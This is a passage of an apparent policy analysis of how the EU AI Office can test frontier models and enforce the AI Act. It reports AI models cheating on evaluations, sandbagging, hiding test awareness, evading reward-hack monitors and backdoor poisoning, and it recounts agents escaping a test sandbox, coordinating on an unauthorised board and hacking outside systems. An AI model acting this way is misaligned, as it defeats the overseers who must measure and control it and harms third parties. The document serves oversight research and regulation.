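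(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true rate could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two.

Even this limit assumes that the tests are independent and that the scorer recognises every failure. If the supervisor wrote 100 prompts and ran each one 100 times, there might in effect be only 100 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 3 in 100. If the scorer misses one dangerous answer in five, the limit rises from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000.

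The assumption that the tests resemble real use is the hardest to satisfy. If the supervisor picks 10,000 requests at random from ordinary traffic, and one request in 100,000 concerns pathogens, the sample will probably contain none. If the supervisor writes 10,000 requests about pathogens, nobody knows how closely they resemble what attackers will ask. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Once one attacker finds a phrasing that works and shares it, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

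In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite research in which small wording changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. They propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and a range of inputs, and that statistical tools then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without access to the model's internals. They compare this to aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

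To show a failure rate below one in a billion per use, the supervisor would need about three billion tests without a failure. At one cent each, the tests would cost €30 million, and A's next model would need a new set. The proposal to fix the acceptable risk in advance is good because it would separate a political decision from a technical one. But Levy and Perl's tools measure accidental failures, not deliberate attacks, so they are much better suited to the automatic braking system Levy and Perl demonstrate them on than to A's claim about pathogens.

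### Hidden reasoning and versions without safeguards

Testing a version without safeguards quickly shows whether a model that refuses questions about a virus could have answered them. Suppose the public version gives useful answers to 2% of a set of dangerous questions and the version without safeguards to 60%. Then A can no longer claim that its model lacks the ability, and its case for safety depends entirely on the refusals and filters. If both versions score 2%, A's claim becomes much more credible, though someone could still train the ability into the model.

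The hidden reasoning helps explain a score. A model might fail a task because it lacked the skill, misread the question or deliberately didn't try, and its chain of thought may show which. Companies already give some outsiders this access, as all four did in METR's pilot.

METR (2026) also had the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, and still couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded those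 attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But another tester, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A supervisor who sees only the model's reasoning can't tell whether the newer model was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without saying so.

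Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It claims only that a model can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about something without some of it appearing in the text. In one test of whether models could complete a secret side task without giving themselves away, the success rate in long chains of thought was still low but getting worse, rising from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Finding a plan to deceive the user in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence against the model, but finding nothing suspicious is only modest evidence in its favour.

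### Access to the weights

With access to the weights, the supervisor can examine the model's internal calculations and train the model further to see what behavior emerges. Of the two methods, further training has stronger evidence of usefulness.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic compared the two. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditing team first had 160 person-hours, or four people for a week, to prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes to check the models' activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it wrongly flagged all three harmless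 models and missed one of the sandbagging models.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing. But training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. This matters less for a supervisor than it seems, because to judge whether A's model can help with a pathogen, the AI Office needs to know the model's full ability, but not whether earlier underperformance was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore than one that underperforms without being made to, and five models are too few to estimate a success rate.

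Sheshadri and colleagues tested interpretability on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
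| Conversation, plus the three best black-box tools in turn | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus tools that need the weights | Below the best black-box tools in every case |

The tools that need the weights helped with some models, raising the average success rate on one of the easier groups from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that the researchers had trained most thoroughly not to confess, the tools made the agent slightly worse. It sometimes followed false leads, or had the right clue but failed to draw the right conclusion. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a more capable investigator might have used the same clues better.

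*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found a similar pattern. Interpretability tools helped an auditor discover what a model was concealing, but a black-box technique in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer worked better. Many of the successful "black-box" tools in both studies require options like this, which an ordinary API may not offer. The AI Office should always ask for these options, because A can provide them without handing over its weights.

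All these experiments used planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that models had picked up without anyone intending it. In one case, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had worked in earlier audits gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

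The test was narrow and excluded methods that alter the model's internal calculations. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer a model's intentions from its weights. The experiments that revealed the causes needed only black-box access and cost about one or two dollars per behaviour.

The best reason to demand weight access is that some of A's claims are about what people could do with the weights. If A plans to publish them, or says that a thief could do little with them, the supervisor can try to train the model further to remove its refusals and see how much effort that takes. Success refutes the claim, but failure shows only that this team couldn't do it with this budget.

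### Access to the training process

Some facts about a model's safety leave hardly any trace in the finished model. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the programs that score the model during training see its chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would weaken the evidence from hidden reasoning described above. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

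Two earlier models had the same problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that the error went unnoticed for a long time and followed a smaller one of the same kind. OpenAI found similar errors when it built a system to scan the records of its earlier training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An outside tester with only the finished models could hardly have found any of these errors. The AI Office should therefore ask for records showing what the scoring programs had access to before it relies on a model's reasoning.

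A test score is also less reliable if the model saw the questions during training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some evaluations had leaked into Anthropic's training data. The supervisor can check for this by searching the data for the test questions, or avoid the problem by writing new ones.

Searching the training data was also the only method that worked well against Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty. They mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture and had another model rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted examples. When 3.1% was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation is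 enough to start an investigation.

Random samples would work much less well on the data for a frontier model. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If A's 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents, a random sample of a million documents would have less than a 2% chance of including any of 250 planted ones, so the supervisor would have to scan everything. If a cheap model could do this for ten cents per million tokens, the scan would cost €1.5 million, which is affordable for an important case. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent to any such scan.

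Anthropic reports that its monitors of the training process caught about 90% of the "reward hacks" on which it tested them, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. When the model could rewrite the examples repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the rewritten tricks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard. It also lists problems that no monitor of this kind would catch, such as bad behaviour that a model learns from many individually harmless examples.

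Training records can therefore confirm or refute specific statements about what A did, but they don't reveal everything that the model learned. If future models misbehave less, METR still considers deep access to internal systems essential for checking whether they have improved or have merely learned to evade the monitors. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish this. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the problem of combining evidence from data, conversations and model internals "largely unsolved".

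### Checking claims about compute, data and the deployed model

A supervisor who has A's records still has to decide whether to believe them. The simplest way to check the compute total is to compare A's figures with someone else's records, such as an electricity bill. Suppose each of A's 20,000 chips, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Over 53 days they would use about 36 gigawatt-hours. A bill for 10 gigawatt-hours would mean that A had overstated its compute or used another data centre. A bill for 60 gigawatt-hours would prove little, because the same building may have done other work. This check needs no new technology, but it only catches large discrepancies.

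A more precise method is to repeat parts of the training. Suppose A saved 1,000 intermediate versions at equal intervals. The supervisor could pick one at random, run A's program on the data that A says came next, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. On 1,000 chips, each repetition would take about a day and cost around €50,000 at the prices used earlier. If A had misreported 5% of the intervals, the supervisor would need to repeat 59 randomly chosen intervals for a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported interval, at a total cost of about €3 million. The method would check the compute and the data together. But it is still at the research stage, and the small differences between runs that are normal on large clusters make it hard to define a match.

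The supervisor can check whether two model files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one parameter of the model changes the hash. This technique is fully mature. Comparing hashes can show that the file the AI Office tested is the one A registered, but not that A's servers use that file to answer customers.

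To check whether the public service runs the model that was tested, the supervisor could send the same prompts to both and compare the answers. If the tested version gives a particular answer 70% of the time and the public one 60%, about 350 answers from each would usually reveal the difference. The supervisor should buy access under an ordinary customer's name, since A could otherwise send the AI Office's requests to a different version. This works today, but a small difference may have an innocent explanation, such as A serving a compressed version of the model that is cheaper to run.

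Two newer techniques could replace some of this trust with cryptography. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or alter what happens inside, and then signs a statement of what it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data it used. Charnock and colleagues expect both to need more work before anyone can rely on them at scale. The calculations are still too demanding for very large models, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. The AI Office could start pilot projects, but should not let developers delay ordinary access by promising cryptographic proof later.

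### Theft, trade secrets and weak tools

The most serious objection to weight access is the risk of theft. A's 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 800 gigabytes, less than many laptops can store.

But the supervisor can usually work with the weights without receiving a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators examine activations or train the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The weights also stay there when evaluators work on site. If A's system let no more than one gigabyte a day leave the testing environment, copying the whole model would take over two years. The AI Office should hold its own copy only if it has a specific reason to distrust A's servers, such as a suspicion that A has swapped the model.

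Deeper access also exposes trade secrets. Someone who sees the exact probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and part of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries handle these risks with temporary accounts, access only to what each person needs, on-site reading rooms, and a log of who opened which file. These measures take up A's staff time, but A has to set up most of them only once.

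The companies have a better argument when they say that interpretability is too weak to justify the risk. Experiments so far largely support the claim that it is weak. If the AI Office asked for A's weights only to find out whether the model has hidden aims, it would probably get a long list of ambiguous clues. But neither testing what further training brings out nor comparing hashes depends on interpretability.

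Time may limit evaluators more than technology does. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had 240 person-hours for five models and misjudged most of them, although they were allowed to examine the models' activations and, in the second phase, train the models on up to sixteen examples. A supervisor who has the weights for only a few days may learn less than one who has two months with a version without safeguards.

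## Ordering measures and fines, and what the Commission has done since August 2026

Suppose the AI Office runs its own tests on company A's model and finds that the model gives people without laboratory training serious help in making a pathogen. Company A stated the opposite in its Model Report, and the model is on sale across the EU. The Commission can make A add safeguards, take the model off the market, fine A, or combine these steps.

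### Measures and binding commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure from a provider:

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the EU representative;
2. measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level;
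3. restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The first item, at least as adopted in 2024, does not mention the stricter duties in Article 55. If A's tests for biological risk were poor, the Commission could fine A for breaching Article 55, but it could order better safeguards only under the second item, after evaluating the model. The third item has no such condition. As written, the rules would therefore let the Commission withdraw A's model without an evaluation, but require one before it could order A to filter the model's answers. A court would probably annul a withdrawal if a filter would have been enough, so the Commission will want an evaluation in most serious cases.

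Before it orders a measure, the Commission must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the case is too urgent. This rule comes from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which Article 94 of the AI Act applies to model providers.

The Commission can also begin with a structured dialogue. If A then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. A might promise to check the identity of customers who ask about virology, and to repeat its experiment with eighty people in each group under an independent expert. The Commission could get these changes within weeks, while an order might take much longer if A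 contested it.

The consequences are less clear if A breaks its promise. The Act allows a fine for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, and A could argue that the Commission never requested something A had offered. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by listing broken commitments as a separate ground for a fine. Article 6 of the Commission's implementing regulation allows it to reopen a closed case if A breaks its commitments, if A's information was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission would then still have to prove the original breach, perhaps two years later. It should therefore insist on dates and measurable results in every commitment, and formally request the promised step as soon as A fails to meet a commitment.

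### What recall can mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system from reaching further customers. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

These definitions are easy to apply to a model that runs on A's own servers. A withdrawal would mean accepting no new customers in the EU, and a recall would mean switching the model off for existing ones. A could do either in an afternoon. After a recall, Company B's hiring tool would stop working the same day, although B had done nothing wrong. The Commission could limit the damage by restricting only the dangerous uses or by giving customers like B a few weeks to move to another model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises firms that build on such models to design their software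 so that they can change models without rebuilding it.

If A has published the weights, a recall can achieve much less. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded them. A could remove its own copy from public websites and ask everyone else to delete theirs, but an order under Article 93 binds only A. The people who most want the dangerous ability are the least likely to delete their copies. Even if 99% of the 50,000 did so, 500 copies would remain, and any of their owners could upload the file again.

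Such an order would still lead most businesses to stop building on the model, and large hosting sites would probably remove it, but the order would do little to stop a determined attacker. To keep the model from such an attacker, the Commission would have to block its release, using evidence available before the Model Report arrives, for example from A's safety framework, an outside evaluator or a whistleblower.

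Withdrawal also applies only within the EU. A criminal outside the EU could still use A's model against a European hospital unless A chose to change or withdraw it everywhere.

### Interim measures

The Commission may not have time for a full evaluation in an emergency, so Article 5 of its regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find "prima facie", meaning on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the rules.

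The second condition could cause trouble if A has tested its model carefully and reported everything, but someone later discovers a dangerous ability that the tests missed. A may not have broken any rule. If so, the Commission would have to use Article 93, which allows it to order a withdrawal without a breach.

The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge. The AI Act does not mention them for models. It authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a provider could argue that a sales ban is neither. By contrast, the legislators themselves gave the Commission this power in the Digital Services Act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, and that an interim measure only does so sooner. This is reasonable, but the Commission would be safer if it cited Article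 93 in the decision imposing the measure.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the current official text, sets one ceiling for all fines on model providers. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider, intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the rules that apply to it;
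- fails to comply with a request for information or documents, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

If A's turnover is €40 billion, the ceiling is 3% of that, or €1.2 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the ceiling is €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The largest possible fine would be about eleven days' turnover for A and about eight weeks' for the start-up. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small companies, although every fine must be proportionate.

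Some published accounts give figures that do not appear in Article 101. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or denying access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, gives a range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover to €35 million or 7%. The 7% maximum applies to violations of the Act's bans on certain AI practices.

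With a lower ceiling of 1%, A would risk a fine of at most €400 million for refusing access to its model. If it had a breach to hide, it might prefer that to an evaluation that could lead to a fine of €1.2 billion. Under the actual text, A can be fined as much for refusing access as for the breach itself.

A long refusal would still be easier to sustain under the AI Act than under the Digital Services Act, which allows daily penalties. Article 101 refers in passing to a "periodic penalty payment", but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power mentions only fines. The Commission must take the duration of a breach into account, so it should fine A more for a year's refusal than for a month's, but the fine would not rise automatically each day.

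The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, and any commitments A made under Article 93 or the Code. A company that signed the Code and followed most of it could therefore expect a lower fine than one that ignored it. Fines can be lower than the ceiling, and there is no decision yet to show what a typical fine would be.

### From preliminary findings to the courts

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send A its preliminary findings and let A respond. The implementing regulation gives A at least 21 days, although A can ask for more. A's reply can be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. These limits should help a small team, because a large company could otherwise send it more than it could read.

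A can also get access to the Commission's file after receiving the preliminary findings. A itself gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's confidential information removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom A has named in advance can normally see the other documents in full, but may not show them to A. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help A's defence. This could protect an evaluator or one of A's small customers. Neither A nor these outside lawyers and experts can see internal documents of the AI Board and the Scientific Panel.

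The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. An information request, a demand for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If A gave a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission could normally fine it until March 2032. A request to A about the matter in June 2030 would extend this to June 2035, and further requests could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Time spent in the EU courts over a Commission decision does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, with similar rules on interruptions.

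A can ask the EU courts to annul either a measure or a fine. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals one risks paying more. The courts can't redesign a safeguard. If they find that a filter ordered for A's model was unnecessary and annul the order, the Commission has to start again with a different one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident most likely to test these powers happened in July 2026, before the Commission could use them. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents when, according to The Next Web, two of its models, including the flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet through a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

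The Next Web reported that the agents wanted to steal the hidden answers to their evaluation. In August, METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. They also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Either motive would have been a warning about the models, but the number of agents is more useful to a supervisor judging OpenAI's safeguards, because a test environment is hard to call isolated if more than a thousand agents can exchange messages there.

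Other cases soon became public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers published details of how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, in May.

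According to Foo, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. The officials gave no date for either report, so their statement doesn't establish that the companies met the Code's deadline, which is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The same problem arose over the Graz wiki. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen thinks the date matters because the Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Commission could make a simple improvement by publishing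 the date it receives each report, even if it keeps the contents confidential.

### What the Act could and could not require

In July 2026, OpenAI already had duties under Article 55, including assessing the risks from developing its models and protecting those models adequately. But the Act did not require OpenAI to ask permission before it tested the hacking skills of more than a thousand agents. The Commission could not have inspected the test environment, and its powers to demand information and evaluate models began only on 2 August.

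An order to withdraw the models from the EU market would not have stopped the attack either, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test. The most useful order would have been to isolate the agents properly or run fewer of them at once. The Commission could order either as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation had raised serious concern, and it could hardly complete an evaluation during an attack.

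Fining OpenAI for the break-in itself would also be difficult. EU law generally does not allow a penalty that did not apply when the conduct took place, and Article 101 has applied only since 2 August. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined whether OpenAI afterwards reassessed the risk, repaired its test environments and gave complete answers to the Commission's questions. A failure that continued into August could also be grounds for a fine.

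The companies can also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, an objection lawyers made in October, according to Constantin. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on sale in the EU when the test took place. If Sol was on sale then, OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess its risks, and an attack by Sol's agents was relevant evidence.

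The location of the victims also matters, because the Act's powers over systemic risk concern risks "at Union level" and Tech Policy Press describes Hugging Face as an American platform. A break-in at an American company can still be evidence of a danger to Europe, since the same agents could attack a company in Berlin. The argument would be much easier to make with proof that the agents had affected European organisations.

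### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without risking a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception, so a model provider that ignored one of these requests could be fined.

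Commission spokesman Regnier said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). He said one set of requests covered safety and security, and the other mainly covered copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as confirming that this was the first use of the new powers. She did not name the companies.

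Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether the two had received any. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, the AI Office had sent both companies requests because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc dates these requests to October.

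The most likely explanation is that the AI Office first relied on its existing contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and turned to formal requests when the voluntary documents were not enough. If so, the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations received no formal request in August, while others received one for a routine check. This was understandable, because both companies were already talking to the Office, but a formal request has the advantage that a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

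In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Office asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. After the Hugging Face incident, the Office should not accept a "yes" without evidence. It could ask for the network rules in force on a particular day and the results of the company's last attempt to break out of its own test environment.

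The questions on external evaluation could reveal weaknesses in the testing that are not apparent from a Model Report. A company can truthfully report that an outsider tested its model even if the outsider had only three days and ordinary API access. The Office therefore needs to know the terms of each evaluation as well as its results.

### From the recall warning to the December reports

On 11 September, Regnier made the Commission's sharpest public statement so far. Asked about OpenAI's agents, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

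The statement was accurate about the law, but the Commission was not close to recalling anything. It had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models, and ENISA tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra using access negotiated with the companies. Such a threat may still encourage a company to offer commitments, but it will become less effective if the Commission repeats it without taking the steps a recall would require.

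The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission says the panel discussed incidents of loss of control, how well developers can still monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that Virkkunen thought existing legislation could deal with rogue systems.

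In November, according to Uuk's summary of a report by Rapporteur, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions partly overlap with the October requests, so it is not clear whether this was a second round of requests or a fuller account of the first.

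The questions fit the legal problems well. Answers about effects in the EU could help show a risk at Union level, and answers about changed practices concern conduct after 2 August, when fines became possible. The answer to the first question is the hardest to check, because a company can count only the incidents it noticed. Ideally, the Commission would repeat the search on a sample of the company's logs.

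In their open letter that month, the three civil society organisations that had asked for checks on compute claims also urged EU leaders to use every available step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They are right that information requests alone are not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous. But the Commission needed answers to its requests before it could evaluate a model for compliance, although it could investigate a systemic risk without them.

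On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest precedent. That law's strictest duties began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a formal request for information that October and opened proceedings on 18 December, less than four months after the duties began. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. Christoph points out that none of these early cases led to a fine within the first year.

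The AI Office was quicker to send requests, taking about three weeks instead of seven. It has been slightly slower to open proceedings, since it had announced none by 6 December, just over four months after its powers began. If it opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, the pace will be similar.

The later steps took much longer. The Commission sent X its first preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that speed, a case opened against a model provider in January 2027 would end around the beginning of 2029. By then, the provider would probably have replaced the model several times. A fine could still deter other companies, but measures or binding commitments would have to come much earlier to protect anyone from the model.

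The Commission will probably also need longer to gather evidence about a failed test environment than it did about X, unless it demands access early. Much of the evidence about X, including how it labelled its accounts, was on its public website, whereas evidence about a failed test environment is on the company's own servers.

| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal requests for information | More than 30 companies had received them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had replied |
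| Evaluation of a model under Article 92 | None announced |
| Interim measures | None announced |
| Requested measures or binding commitments | None announced |
| Proceedings for a fine | None announced, but reportedly in preparation against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Preliminary findings and fines | None announced |

Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but would not give the Commission any new power to investigate. It can already demand access to a model, and opening a case would not oblige it to do so. The Commission would learn more about the two companies' models from an evaluation, which would also allow it to order specific safeguards, but it must consult the AI Board before starting one. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, so an evaluation before then would require an extra meeting or a written opinion.

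## Staff, money and expertise for enforcement

If the AI Board agreed to an evaluation, the AI Office's safety unit would be mainly responsible for carrying it out. The unit has about 40 people to oversee all the systemic-risk models on the EU market.

### How many people work on enforcement

In June 2026, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for late July, and a New York Times article summarised by Uuk gives about 40 for September.

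Four of the AI Office's six units deal with subjects such as robotics, health and innovation, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the other two, for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, had 71 people between them when enforcement began. That leaves 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit, which presumably employs most of the lawyers who would handle a case against company A.

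Politis reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, gives the number as 38. In slides from December 2025, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks under the Omnibus and could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which also leaves 38. If these are the same posts, the Commission requested them to supervise AI systems such as chatbots, and they should not all be counted as reinforcements for testing frontier models.

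The Commission also estimated that national authorities would together have needed 117 posts for the same tasks. Centralising them therefore saves public money, but it adds work for an office that already has too few specialists.

| Team | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | More than 140 | June 2026 |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | June to September 2026 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | July 2026 |
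| The Commission's Digital Services Act team | About 200 (target) | End of 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, including about 90 technical staff | August 2025 |

The UK figures come from Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The UK institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can spend nearly all their time studying advanced models. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's starting budget of €46.5 million. Even METR, a non-profit, raised more than that budget in commitments in six months of 2026.

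The target for the Digital Services Act team comes from a promise by Virkkunen, reported in an opinion piece by the German MEP Axel Voss in the European Business Review. In *Answer for question E-001868/25*, Virkkunen (2025) gave a goal of 202 full-time posts, apparently for the same team. Christoph adds that this team could draw on years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office has no comparable experience of testing models against a company's wishes.

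### How many models the Office could test

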